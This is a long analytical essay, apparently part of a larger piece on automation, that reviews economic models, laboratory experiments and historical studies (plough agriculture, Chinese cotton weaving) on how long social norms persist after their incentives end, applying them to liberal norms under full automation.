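Parents may teach a norm because they believe in it, whether or not it benefits their children. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models parents who care about their children but judge the children's choices by their own values. A mother who values free speech wants her son to value it too, even if he would earn more by keeping quiet.

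Suppose that every adult holds either norm *a* or norm *b*. A parent with norm *a* passes it on at home with probability τₐ, and a parent with norm *b* does so with probability τ_b. A child whose parents fail copies a randomly chosen adult. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, give the resulting change as

d*q*/d*t* = *q*(1 − *q*)(τₐ − τ_b).

Here *q* is the share of adults who hold norm *a*, 1 − *q* is the share who hold norm *b*, and d*q*/d*t* is the change in *q* per generation. The product *q*(1 − *q*) is largest when the population is evenly split, so a widespread norm declines slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it becomes rare.

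The norm's material payoff is not in this equation, and it affects the shares only if it changes how successfully parents teach. If both kinds of parent are equally successful, the shares never change, even if norm *a* has had no material payoff for centuries. If the probability of successful teaching is 50% for *a* and 60% for *b*, a norm that 90% of adults hold loses less than one percentage point in the first generation and takes about 24 generations to fall by half. With fixed probabilities, even a small disadvantage eventually eliminates the norm.

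*Cultural Transmission* (2020), a reference article on these models, notes that fixed probabilities also imply faster assimilation for smaller minorities, which conflicts with evidence that cultural traits are resilient. Bisin and Verdier's solution is to let parents choose how hard to try. If 90% of adults hold a norm, a child who copies a random adult will probably acquire it anyway, so parents can relax. If only 10% hold it, parents who want their children to have it must do nearly all the work themselves. In the simplest version, parents with norm *a* succeed with probability (1 − *q*)*V*ₐ and parents with norm *b* with probability *qV*_b, where *V* measures how much each kind of parent would mind having a child with the other norm. The shares stop changing when these probabilities are equal, at

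*q* = *V*ₐ / (*V*ₐ + *V*_b).

Suppose that *V* is 0.6 for parents who hold a liberal norm and 0.2 for the rest. The share of the population holding the norm then settles at 75%. If the labor incentive disappears and liberal parents come to care only as much as the others, *V* becomes 0.2 for both groups and the share falls toward 50%. The first half of that 25-point fall takes about eight generations, or two centuries, and the share never drops below 50%.

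This result depends on parents trying harder as their norm becomes rarer, but they might give up instead. Teaching a child to respect rights may be easier with help from like-minded schools and neighbors. Bisin and Verdier also found a pressure toward uniformity when parents' effort rises with the share of people who agree with them. Their survey describes another danger, in a model with two extreme ideologies and a moderate one. If extremists dislike the opposite extreme at least twice as much as they dislike moderates, they work so hard to raise children who share their views that moderates die out.

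The assumption that children who don't learn the norm from their parents copy a random adult matters too. Suppose liberal parents succeed half the time, but a hostile government controls the schools and media so tightly that all other children learn the opposite. The liberal share would halve in each generation. Even so, a norm that parents teach from conviction should usually last longer than one that people copy only because copying is easy.

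### Norms that depend on expectations

People may also follow a norm they don't believe in because they expect others to punish them for breaking it. Suppose a president wants ten senior officials to defy a court, and each will do so once enough colleagues have. Two of them need to see one colleague do it first, and the other eight need to see two, three, four and so on up to nine, respectively. Nobody will go first, so all ten obey the court.

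Now one of the two most willing officials becomes prepared to defy the court alone. The other follows, making two. The colleague who was waiting for two then joins, followed by the one who was waiting for three, and so on until all ten have joined. The average number of colleagues that an official waits for has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5. If the colleague who was waiting for two had been waiting for three, the defiance would have stopped at two officials.

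A half-life is of little use for such a norm. Thirty years earlier, each official might have waited for at least six colleagues to break it first. Support for the norm weakened a great deal over those thirty years, but an observer would have seen full obedience throughout. The economist Timur Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. People hide what they think of a regime, so nobody knows how close it is to falling. Acemoglu and the economist Matthew Jackson study how people use past behavior to guess what others will do next, and how one prominent person, whose actions everyone can see, can change those guesses. Researchers have also produced sudden tipping of this kind in laboratory experiments.

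Expectations can also preserve a norm indefinitely. If every official believes the others will side with the court, each has a reason to obey it, even if none values the rule of law and the labor incentive ended a century ago.

### Democratic values and institutions

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of democracy assumes that an elite cannot take the vote back. Besley and Persson's *Democratic Values and Institutions* (2019) drops that assumption and lets rulers abolish democracy whenever they would benefit. The share of "concerned" citizens restrains rulers in this model. These citizens value democracy enough to protest for it when the burden of protesting is not too great, while other citizens are passive.

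In each period, the group in power first learns how much it would gain from autocracy. The gain might be large because the group could keep the state's oil revenue, or because it would lose an election. The group then chooses democracy, or chooses autocracy and pays for forces to put down protests. When there are more concerned citizens, protests are larger and more likely to succeed, so autocracy is less attractive. Institutions also affect values. Concerned citizens take satisfaction in democracy and suffer under autocracy, and the model assumes that a set of values spreads when it brings people more satisfaction than distress.

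Suppose that rulers always choose autocracy if fewer than 30% of citizens are concerned, and always choose democracy if more than 70% are. In between, they choose autocracy only when the gain is large. This middle range contains a critical share, say 50%, above which democratic values grow and below which they shrink.

In a hypothetical country where 65% of citizens are concerned, a one-off oil windfall may tempt the rulers into autocracy. But values in the model respond to what people expect in a typical period, which still favors democracy, so the concerned share keeps growing and democracy returns. Once that share passes 70%, a similar windfall has no effect. If a permanent new source of revenue instead makes autocracy more profitable in every period and raises the critical share to 68%, the same country is now below it. Autocracy becomes more frequent, which discourages concerned citizens,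 and their falling numbers make autocracy safer still. This decline in both institutions and values begins before any citizen's values have changed.

The end of the labor incentive would be a permanent change of this kind. The model's safe range, which seems to include a country where 90% of citizens are concerned, depends on assuming that autocracy can never be worthwhile if everyone is concerned. The model also measures the cost of putting down protests in wages. If machines could put down protests cheaply, the assumption might fail, and no level of public support would then be enough to protect democracy.

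Besley and Persson's survey evidence fits the model but is not a strong test of it. Within the same country, and controlling for birth year, people who were at least 16 when colonial rule ended are about 6 percentage points less likely to express strong support for democracy than people who were younger. The difference for Soviet occupation is about 7 points, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero when the sample includes only countries once under Soviet influence. Besley and Persson present these figures as correlations.

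Their model also conflicts with Bisin and Verdier's on what happens once liberal norms become rare. In the first, supporters of democracy become discouraged and their values die out, but in Bisin and Verdier's, parents teach those values harder and a minority keeps them. Theory alone cannot settle which happens, and the outcome may depend on how severely a government punishes people for what they teach at home.

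### When conditions change faster than a generation

In the copying and parental models, people acquire a norm once, when they are young, and keep it for life. A very fast change in incentives therefore has little effect at first on what most people believe. If the labor incentive disappeared over ten years and 20% of each generation relearned which norm benefits them, about 91% of the old norm would remain at the end of the decade.

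Adults can change their minds, so the half-life of 3.1 generations in the copying example is better understood as 3.1 opportunities to reconsider. A voter might seriously reconsider equal rights once in a lifetime, while a government might review how much it gains from respecting them once every four-year term. With the same 20% relearning each time, the half-life among governments would be about 12 years. Norms that depend on expectations could disappear even faster, because officials can watch one another and change course within days.

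If rapid change continued, people might also stop relying on tradition in general. In the copying model, nobody copies once shocks become frequent enough, and each generation works out for itself what pays. Giuliano and Nunn found that people in richer countries, which have seen more economic change, attach less importance to tradition. They call it speculative to conclude that economic change weakens tradition, since people who care less about tradition may also get rich faster. But if that conclusion is right, the wealthy democracies likely to automate first may have fewer copiers than the 80% in the example.

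In Besley and Persson's model, rulers can replace democracy in a single period, while values take much longer to adjust. After a fast transition, most citizens might still want to resist, but their values would protect them only if they could still inflict significant losses on rulers who repressed them.

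## Laboratory experiments that remove an incentive

An experimenter can reward people for following a norm, stop the reward, and count how many still follow it. If the experimenter assigns the reward at random, the rewarded and unrewarded groups should otherwise be alike, so any later difference too large to be luck must come from the earlier incentive. Historical studies can rarely establish the cause so firmly. But the norms in these experiments are only minutes or weeks old, and people gain a few dollars at most by breaking them.

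### Habits from a game where cooperation paid

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Cooperating can earn a player more when the same two people play repeatedly, because a defector risks losing the partner's cooperation in later rounds.

*Habits of Virtue*, by Peysakhovich and Rand, used repeated games to give people different habits. The first experiment involved 96 people at a Harvard laboratory. In one version of the game, each round had a 7 in 8 chance of leading to another with the same partner. Cheating a cooperative partner brought 1 extra unit of money at once but could cost 3 units in every later round, of which there were seven on average. In the other version, cheating brought 2 extra units and the chance of another round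 was only 1 in 8, so the expected later loss was about 0.4 units. Players learned to cooperate in the first version and to cheat in the second.

After less than 20 minutes of this, everyone moved on to anonymous games played only once. In one, the dictator game, a player divides money with a stranger who has to accept the result. Players from the cooperative version gave away 22.7% of the money, and players from the other version gave 9.5%. The gap was similar (27.4% against 16.5%) when Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the test online with 237 Americans and recipients who had not played the first stage. In another experiment, with 122 people, players from the cooperative version were also more willing to spend their own money to punish someone who had treated a third person selfishly.

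The dictator game resembles the position of a ruler after full automation, because the recipient has nothing to offer or withhold. Earlier incentives still affected how much people gave. But the whole sum was worth about $3.33, so the habit of cooperating increased giving by only about 44 cents. A ruler might gain a large part of a country's wealth by violating people's rights.

The habit also seemed to depend on not thinking carefully. Peysakhovich and Rand gave the first group three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The earlier game clearly affected the 65 people who made at least one mistake, but had no clear effect on the 31 who made none. This would fit the copying model, in which well-advised rulers drop an outdated norm sooner than most people. The evidence is weak, though, because a sample of 31 could easily miss a moderate effect.

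Peysakhovich and Rand did not measure how long the habit lasted. Their players got no results between the one-off games, so they had no chance to learn that generosity no longer paid. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two experiments in which players did have that chance. Cooperation dropped sharply but not completely when it stopped paying, then decayed to a very low level. They also cite studies that found little or no carry-over, and one in which competitive markets left people less concerned with fairness for some time afterward.

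### After a rule ends

Peysakhovich and Rand had no neutral group, so they could not tell whether one version had made people more generous or the other had made them less generous. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) included a neutral group in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*. They put 464 students in Maastricht and Zurich into groups of four. In each round, each player received 20 points and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. A player got back only half of each point contributed, so a purely selfish player would contribute nothing.

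The groups played two such games side by side for 20 rounds. In most groups, one of the games had a minimum contribution, and anyone who gave less lost all earnings from that game for the round. The experimenters then dropped this rule. Everyone played one more round with the same group and one with strangers, without learning the results until the end of the session.

The table shows how many more points the average player contributed in groups that had a rule than in groups that never did, first in the last five rounds under the rule and then after it ended.

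| How the minimum was set | Under the rule | After it, same group | After it, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters fixed it at 20 | 12.6 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Experimenters raised it gradually | 11.5 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Players voted, and the lowest vote won | 11.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Players chose 0 or 20 by majority vote | 11.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

When the experimenters had fixed the minimum at 20, about a quarter of the rule's effect survived among people who already knew one another, and about an eighth among strangers. Among strangers, only the third version left a statistically significant difference. The majority vote left almost no effect in either group, although nearly everyone had contributed the maximum under it. An incentive can therefore work very well, with most people's consent, and still leave hardly any habit behind. Engl and colleagues could not explain why the vote had so little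 lasting effect.

The fixed minimum's lasting effect was mostly to prevent a decline in contributions. Before the main part of the experiment, players in every version contributed about 11.5 points. Those who then played without a rule were contributing 7 by the end, while those who had played under the fixed minimum contributed 10.4 to the same group. The rule had not made them more generous than they had been at the start. It had probably prevented some of the disappointments that made other groups less generous, since players who had followed it also expected more from their partners and were more willing to match what others gave. If the labor incentive has protected liberal norms in this way, the disappointments could begin once it ends.

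### How quickly the carry-over faded

Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2018), in *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation*, let people keep playing so they could measure decay. The 46 participants, mostly students at the École Polytechnique in France, each played about 20 short prisoner's dilemmas, with a new random partner every time. A random draw decided whether defectors in a given game would pay a fine.

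In the later games, a fine raised cooperation by about 36 percentage points while it was in force, and a fine in the previous game raised it by about 5 points. Nearly all of that 5-point effect came through the previous partner's behavior. The fine had made that partner more likely to cooperate, and people who had just met a cooperative partner were 13 points more likely to cooperate with the next one. Once Galbiati and colleagues controlled for the previous partner's behavior, they could not detect any separate effect of having faced a fine.

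Cooperation by the most recent partner added 12.6 points, by the second most recent 10.9, and by the third most recent 3.9. Players played about 20 games in 15 minutes, so most of the effect disappeared in little more than two minutes. Nobody can convert this into a half-life in years, because the players did not grow old or raise children, and a norm followed for forty years may well fade more slowly than one learned in a 45-second game.

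Galbiati and colleagues argue that past fines have a snowball effect, as each person treated well goes on to treat someone else well. But their figures suggest that the effect shrinks at each step. If a fine makes a partner 36 percentage points more likely to cooperate, and having a cooperative partner makes a person 13 points more likely to cooperate in turn, the first step adds about 5 points (0.36 × 0.13). The next step multiplies this by 0.13 again, which leaves less than 1 point. Their direct estimate of the second step is higher, at 5.6 points, but its margin of error runs from about zero to 11.

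The same three economists later studied the early games, in *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* (2024), and found the opposite result. People who had just played with a fine cooperated less in the next game. The economists' explanation is that cooperation without a fine is stronger evidence that someone is decent, because a person facing a fine may cooperate only to avoid it. In their estimates, seeing a partner cooperate without a fine raised later cooperation by 10%, compared with 5% when there was a fine.

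Governments that have needed their citizens' work are like players facing a fine, in that their good behavior is weak evidence of how they would act without the incentive. Once the labor incentive ended, officials and citizens would have to guess how many others were sincerely committed to the old norms. Pessimistic guesses could weaken those norms even if most people were sincere.

### Late parents in Haifa

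The best-known field experiment on this subject added an incentive and then took it away. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, each with about 35 children. The centers closed at four, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centers began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for being at least ten minutes late. The centers dropped the fine after twelve weeks, and Gneezy and Rustichini kept counting late arrivals for four more weeks.

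Late pickups at the six centers rose from an average of 8 a week before the fine to 19.5 in its last four weeks, and averaged 18.7 in the four weeks after it ended. At the other four centers, the number fell gradually from 10 to about 8 over the whole period.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. One is that parents had felt they should not exploit a teacher's kindness, and the fine turned that kindness into a service they could buy. They kept treating it as a service when the price dropped to zero. The other explanation involves no change in values. The contract had never specified a penalty for lateness, so parents may have worried about something serious, such as losing their child's place. They would have inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and would have still believed this after the fine was removed.

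The second explanation applies more directly to rulers. If a president ignores a court and suffers only mild consequences, later presidents learn how weakly the rule was enforced, and restoring it on paper may not make them cautious again. But the original finding may not be general. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, described similar situations to people in online surveys and found that a fine reduced how often they expected to be late. It found no sign of the shift in moral attitudes that the first explanation requires. What people predict in a survey can differ from what parents do, so this does not refute the Haifa result, but four weeks at six centers is weak evidence that a small fine can permanently destroy a norm.

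### When a group abandons a costly norm

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) tested when people drop a norm that they no longer like but expect others to follow. The experimenters divided 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 groups, nearly all with 20 members. In each round, every player met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm. The experimenters then changed the rewards one player at a time until everyone would earn more from green. Two partners who chose different colors both paid a penalty, which was larger for someone whose color was rare, so whoever switched first lost the most.

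Let *b* be the extra reward for choosing one's preferred color, *p* the largest possible penalty and *q* the share of the group that has already switched to green. The average penalty is then higher for green than for blue by *p*(1 − 2*q*). Switching pays as soon as *b* exceeds this difference, which happens when

*q* = 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*.

This tipping threshold is 43% of the group if *b* is 14% of *p*, and 30% if *b* is 40% of *p*. Some people will switch before it benefits them, hoping others will follow, so Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would abandon blue when the threshold was below about 35% and keep it when the threshold was higher.

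They were right about 23 of the 24 groups they tested this on. All six groups with a threshold of 43% kept blue to the end of the experiment, although every member would have earned more if the whole group had switched. All six with a threshold of 30% abandoned it, as did five of the six with a threshold of 23%. The sessions took less than 75 minutes, so nobody knows whether the groups that kept blue would have given it up the next day.

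Andreoni and colleagues then kept the threshold at 43% and tried other ways of starting a collapse. A single poll, in which players stated which color they preferred, led five of six groups to switch. Telling players what people in other groups had come to prefer led four of six to switch. When players could see one another's choices immediately, only one of six groups switched, and players made fewer attempts to switch, apparently because they saw how many others were still choosing blue. With six groups for each method, small differences between these results could be due to chance, but the poll clearly mattered, even though it changed only what players knew about one another and left their rewards and penalties the same.

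Everyone in this experiment came to prefer the alternative, so the players are more like officials and owners than like the public. A small elite could also learn its members' preferences privately, without anything as visible as a poll.

Control over the penalty may matter even more. In one version, the players set the penalty themselves, with equal power over it. They made it so high that five of six groups kept blue, and they raised it over time, apparently to avoid the losses of a transition. A ruler who can pardon allies for defying a court, or dismiss officials who obey it, has far more control than any of those players had, and could lower the threshold for abandoning the norm without changing anyone's opinion of it.

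## Farm and textile work that shaped the standing of women

Laboratory experiments don't show whether norms survive being passed on to children, so researchers have compared peoples whose ancestors did different kinds of work, including work that made women's labor more or less valuable. Equal standing for women is one of the liberal norms, and countries still differ widely over it. In surveys between 1999 and 2004, the share of people who agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce ranged from 3.6% in Iceland to 99.6% in Egypt.

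### The plough and the hoe

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup argued that some of these differences began with farm tools. Ploughing takes upper-body strength, a firm grip and bursts of power, to pull the plough or control the animal pulling it. This gave men an advantage in preparing the soil, which takes about a third of all the time spent on farm work. Ploughing also reduced the need for weeding, which was mostly a job for women and children. And a woman could stop hoeing to look after a child more easily than she could stop driving an ox. Men in plough societies therefore tended to work in the fields and women in and around the house. If people came to see this arrangement as natural, they might keep believing that after they left farming.

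*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested the idea with the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,265 peoples as they lived before industrialization. The Atlas records whether a people used ploughs and how men and women divided the farm work, which Alesina and colleagues scored from 1 (men only) to 5 (women only). Plough societies scored 0.9 points lower, nearly a full standard deviation. In a smaller sample of 186 societies with details on separate tasks, women in plough societies also did less of the planting, crop tending and harvesting.

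To find these peoples' descendants, Alesina and colleagues matched 7,612 living languages to peoples in the Atlas and combined a map of the languages with population estimates for squares about a kilometer wide. This gave them the share of people in each country and district whose ancestors had used the plough.

The table shows their estimates of the difference between having only ancestors who used the plough and having none who did, after controlling for factors such as climate, early development and the country's income.

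| Who is compared | Outcome | Average | Difference with plough ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Women in the labor force | 51% | −12.4 points |
| Countries | Firms with a woman among the main owners | 35% | −15.2 points |
| Countries | Seats in parliament held by women | 12% | −4.8 points |
| People in different countries | Agree that men have more right to scarce jobs | 46% | +19.3 points |
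| People in different districts of one country | Agree that men have more right to scarce jobs | 47% | +10.0 points |
| Women of different ethnic groups in one district | In the labor force | 49% | −4.0 points |
| Daughters of immigrants to the United States | In the labor force | 60–63% | −4.3 to −6.2 points |
| Children of immigrants in Europe | Agree that men have more right to scarce jobs | 32–35% | +7.0 to +9.4 points |

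The differences between plough countries and others are large. The gap in parliamentary seats held by women is two fifths of the average. It becomes clear only after controlling for income, because plough countries tend to be richer and richer countries elect more women. But plough ancestry accounts for only 6% of the variation between countries in women's employment and 3% in the seats they hold.

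Newer incentives can also override an old norm. Among American women aged 35 to 44, labor force participation rose from 25% to 46% between 1950 and 1970, a bigger change than the gap between plough and non-plough countries. Before industrialization, farms in the northeastern United States had little work for women, and the economic historians Claudia Goldin and Kenneth Sokoloff found that this was why many of them went into the early factories.

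Europeans have ploughed for thousands of years and now have fairly equal gender roles, which seems to contradict the theory. Alesina and colleagues answer that Western countries are less exceptional than many of their citizens suppose. In 2000 the United States ranked 47th of 181 countries for women's participation in the labor force and 50th of 156 for women's share of national political positions. The results also hold when the researchers exclude Europe and the countries that Europeans settled, and when they separately exclude sub-Saharan Africa, where many peoples never used the plough. But nearly all Europeans descend from people who used the plough, so the theory cannot explain why Swedes and Italians differ.

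The effects shrink in narrower comparisons. Within countries, the surveys show only a marginally significant difference in attitudes to jobs and no difference in women's employment. The surveys did not identify each person's ethnicity, so Alesina and colleagues relied on district instead. Census records that did identify ethnicity, for 4.5 million women in eight countries, showed the 4-point gap in employment. There was no clear gap in Mongolia, where people lived mainly from herding, or in the Philippines, where Alesina and colleagues could not explain its absence.

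### Wheat and millet

Peoples who already kept women at home may have been quicker to take up the plough, so Alesina and colleagues used the cereals that could grow within 200 kilometers of each people's historical homeland as an instrumental variable. Wheat, barley and rye need a lot of land prepared in a short time and grow best in deep, level soil, so a plough helps greatly. Sorghum and millet have a longer season and tolerate thin, sloping or rocky ground, where a plough is less useful. People make flour, porridge and drinks from both groups, and the yields are similar.

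This method gave larger effects than the plain comparisons: 21.6 points for women's labor force participation, 17.5 for firm ownership and 6.5 for seats in parliament. Alesina and colleagues suggest the plain comparisons understate the effects because advanced societies were more likely to adopt the plough, and their descendants are now richer and have more women in paid work.

The 21.6-point estimate for employment is probably too high, however. In their estimates, going from a homeland where none of the arable land suited wheat, barley and rye to one where all of it did raised plough use by 74 percentage points and lowered women's participation today by 10.6 points. Dividing 10.6 by 0.74 gives an effect of about 14 points, close to the plain comparison. Land that suited sorghum and millet had no clear effect on plough use, yet was associated with 18.9 points higher participation. That increase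 cannot have come through the plough, so the choice of cereal seems to affect women's work by some other route as well. Estimates from the two groups of crops also fail the standard test of consistency for employment, though they pass it for firm ownership and seats in parliament. The same unknown route may have affected the 14-point estimate too.

### What immigrants' children inherit

A country with a plough tradition may have laws, tax rules and employers that discourage women from working, whatever the women believe. Alesina and colleagues separated beliefs from surroundings by comparing the children of immigrants from different countries who all grew up in the same one. An American woman whose parents came from a plough country faces the same laws as a neighbor whose parents did not. Yet she is about 6 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force when both her parents came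 from the same country, and about 4 points less likely when the comparison uses only one parent's birthplace.

Alesina and colleagues compared these gaps with the 12.4-point gap between countries and concluded that inherited beliefs may account for 35% to 50% of the plough's effect. The European figures on attitudes gave 36% to 49%. These percentages don't measure how much of a norm survives one generation, because the gap between countries also reflects different laws and job markets, which the immigrants left behind. The European result is also fragile, falling by about half without a control for the income of the parents' country.

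Marriage prospects, as well as inherited belief, could explain why the norm persists. If most men in a community want a wife who stays at home, parents who raise a daughter to expect a career may reduce her chances of a good match. They therefore have a present reason to teach her the old norm, even if nobody in the family has used a plough for a century. On this view, a new incentive sustains the norm after the original one from farm work has gone.

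Two results for the United States fit this explanation. The effect of plough ancestry is about twice as large among married women (9 to 14 points) as among all women. A wife is also 4 to 7 points less likely to be in the labor force if her husband's parents came from a plough country. Alesina and colleagues read the second result as a sign that husbands inherit beliefs too. Both explanations could be right, but the norm would end differently under each. A belief that parents teach out of conviction should fade slowly, but a norm that is worth following because other people hold it resembles the officials' obedience to a court, which can last as long as everyone expects it to and then collapse quickly.

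### Later tests and the missing end date

Two studies have re-examined the link between the plough and women's work. In *The effect of plough agriculture on gender roles*, Baiardi and Naghi (2024) used machine-learning methods that, unlike the original analysis, let the control variables interact and have uneven effects. They found an even larger negative effect than the original analysis did. Their method makes better use of the available controls, but it cannot adjust for unmeasured differences between peoples.

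Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, found that plough ancestry does not predict men's participation in the labor force. If it did, plough ancestry might reflect something about job markets in general. Its link with women's participation held for every year from 1991 to 2022, and its link with an index of women's political power held for every year from 1900 to 2022.

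Vu also looked for evidence of the belief in folklore, using other researchers' scores of how much more violent, independent and physically active men are than women in the world's oral traditions. A typical difference between countries in plough ancestry was associated with a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in this score, and much of the plough's effect on women's employment disappeared once Vu held folklore constant. This supports the idea that the effect works through beliefs, although a tale in which men work outdoors and women stay home may just describe how its tellers lived.

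The plough's effect may last longer in some places than in others. Using Giuliano and Nunn's measure of climate variation between generations, Vu found that the effect was weaker among immigrants' children whose ancestors came from places with an unstable climate, as the copying model predicts. The pattern was clear only in a new and wider sample. In the original samples, it went in the same direction but was too imprecise to distinguish from chance, and the estimates of the plough's own effect also became much less precise.

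*Traditional Agricultural Practices and the Sex Ratio Today* finds that descendants of plough societies have more males relative to females, through selective abortion, infanticide or the neglect of girls, and that the effect is larger in older cohorts. The norm of favoring sons may have weakened among younger parents. But neglect kills girls over many years, so the imbalance could grow as a cohort ages even if parents' attitudes never changed.

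None of these studies estimates how quickly the norm fades, because nobody knows when the incentive ended. The Atlas describes 876 of its peoples as they were between 1900 and 1950, so many of their descendants are only two or three generations removed from the old way of farming, and some still farm. A difference that has lasted three generations is much weaker evidence that norms outlive their incentives than one that has lasted thirty.

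The American frontier has a clearer end date, having closed by about 1890. In *Frontier History and Gender Norms in the United States*, Bazzi, Brodeur and colleagues (2023) describe settlements where men greatly outnumbered women, most women married, families were large and there was little paid work for wives. In counties with more frontier history, women were still less likely to be in the labor force in the twenty-first century. A place usually stayed on the frontier for only decades, so an arrangement that lasts decades may still have effects a hundred years later.

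### When women's weaving paid more than men's work

The plough and the frontier both left behind unequal norms. The argument about AI concerns norms of equal treatment, which might be more fragile because people with power usually gain by dropping them. The best evidence on this comes from China's cotton industry, where a period of well-paid work for women seems to have raised their standing.

Around 1300, according to Xue's *High-Value Work and the Rise of Women* (2021), a woman called Huang Dao Po brought new tools home to Songjiang, near modern Shanghai, from the Li people of Hainan island. One was a spinning wheel with three spindles instead of one. Until then, each weaver had needed three or four spinners to supply her with yarn. The new wheel doubled or tripled a spinner's output, which made cotton cloth worth producing on a large scale. The government created huge demand for cloth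 by collecting taxes partly in it. By 1840, cotton cloth made up about a quarter of China's long-distance trade.

Women wove this cloth at home and taught the skill to their daughters. Historians' estimates of their earnings vary, but all are high. By one estimate, a day's weaving in the late seventeenth century bought 7,684 calories of food, enough for a family. By another, a year's textile work fed 2.7 people, and by a third, an ordinary weaver could earn four times as much as an unskilled male laborer. Xue concludes that weavers brought in about half or more of their household's income. They did so for about five centuries, until machine-made imports began to replace their cloth after 1840.

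Xue used gazetteers, the local histories that Chinese counties and prefectures compiled every few decades, to find where people wove cotton between 1300 and 1840. She compared present-day counties that had a record of cotton weaving with those that did not, 1,474 in all. All were in areas with a Han Chinese majority and a long history of similar laws.

Her main measure of attitudes is the number of boys born for every 100 girls in the 2000 census. The natural figure is between 103 and 107. The average county had 118, because many parents had used ultrasound and abortion to make sure the one child they could legally have was a boy. In counties with a history of cotton weaving, the figure was about 3.5 lower, roughly a quarter of the excess over the natural ratio.

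The government had by then removed some other explanations. From 1949 it required both men and women to work full time and applied the same laws everywhere, and in 2000 women were as likely to be in the labor force in weaving counties as elsewhere. Current differences in women's employment therefore cannot easily account for the gap in births. Other measures point the same way:

- In surveys, people in weaving areas were less likely to agree that men are naturally more capable than women. They did not differ on premarital sex, same-sex marriage, science or trust, so they do not seem to be more liberal in general.
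- In the 1990 census, married couples aged 30 to 50 in weaving areas were about 2 percentage points more likely to list the wife as head of the household, compared with an average of 6%.
- Among company heads in 2000, there was about one more woman for every 100 men, compared with an average of 14.

People in weaving areas might already have thought better of women before 1300. Xue's 2021 draft tried to rule this out by comparing how often women appeared in earlier poetry with births in 2000, but the two need not reflect the same attitude. In a better comparison, described in the paper's current abstract, Xue finds that the cotton boom made poems about women more positive in tone, and that husbands in weaving areas more often moved in with their wives' families. If so, attitudes changed while weaving was still profitable.

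Xue also used an instrumental variable based on humidity, since cotton thread breaks easily in dry air and weaving goes best when the relative humidity is between 60% and 85%. She combined a measure of suitable humidity with closeness to Songjiang, where the new tools first spread, and controlled for each separately. The estimate was 5.6 fewer boys per 100 girls, with a margin of error from about zero to 11. This agrees with the main result but adds little precision.

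The difference in births is harder to interpret because it appeared only in the late 1990s, when parents across the country could easily learn a child's sex before birth. Xue argues that attitudes already differed but parents had lacked an easy way to act on them. Something recent could instead have caused the difference, but Xue checked early industry, Christian missions and the market reforms after 1979, and none of them explained it. If she is right, two populations with different norms can behave alike for a long time, until a new technology makes it easy to act on those norms. Full automation could similarly give rulers an easy way to act on attitudes they already hold.

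### Only well-paid work had an effect

Growing cotton, making hemp or silk cloth and picking tea also employed many women, but brought in much less money. Xue found no sign that any of this work affected births in 2000. She concludes that beliefs about women's abilities change only when women's earnings approach or exceed men's. Cotton weaving had its largest effect in areas with a plough tradition, so five centuries of high earnings apparently partly overcame the older norm.

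This finding suggests that a strong incentive can change people's beliefs and not only their behavior, which is some reason to think liberal norms could outlast the incentives that created them. But the weavers' high earnings lasted more than twice as long as the two centuries or so in which industrial rulers have needed educated workers and mass armies. If deep changes in belief take that long, liberal norms may be less firmly established than the weavers' standing was. The frontier is evidence against this, since it produced lasting effects much faster.

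The same earnings could support a norm that restricted women. *Cotton revolution and widow chastity in Ming and Qing China* (Liang, Wang and Yamauchi, 2021) links the new textile technology to the custom that a widow should not remarry, which most people attribute to Confucian thought. A widow who could support herself by weaving could afford not to remarry. Earnings gave women more choices, but other people's ideals still influenced which choices earned respect.

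### How long the weavers' standing lasted

Xue dates the end of the incentive to 1840, 160 years before the 2000 census, but home weaving ended much later in many places. *From Home Production to Modern Mills* describes a collapse of household textile production in South China that affected who worked in the mills between the 1920s and 1930s. According to *Women's Work and the Politics of Homespun in Socialist China, 1949–1980*, millions of rural women still spent much of their time spinning or weaving after 1949, usually after a full day of collective work in the fields. They were no longer high earners, as weavers had been in 1700, but mothers and daughters in many families still did the work that had once given women their standing.

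The size of the original difference is unknown as well. The gap in births in 2000 was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If attitudes can be put on the same scale, and if the gap shrank at a steady rate, the half-life depends on two guesses:

| Difference in attitudes when weaving stopped paying well | Half-life if that was in 1840 | Half-life if that was in 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 160 years | 80 years |
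| One standard deviation | 80 years | 40 years |

These figures are illustrations, but they all run to decades or centuries, and a smaller original difference would make the half-life longer still. The half-life would fall to ten or twenty years only if the original difference were very large or the incentive ended very late.

### From households to rulers

Parents in the old cotton-weaving counties were still more willing than parents elsewhere to have daughters, even though they no longer needed them to work looms. This is a counterexample to the view that people respect one another's equal standing only while they have an economic reason to.

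But women's work still had economic value after weaving stopped paying. Women went on to work in fields, factories and offices, and the government insisted on it. In the Chinese case, women lost an unusual economic advantage but remained useful. Full automation would leave nearly everyone without economic value, which none of the societies in these studies has experienced.

China's socialist government also supported this norm by promoting equality between the sexes in law and at work, so families who valued daughters had little to fear from the authorities. The evidence does not show whether their attitudes would have survived under a government that wanted women out of public life and controlled what schools taught.

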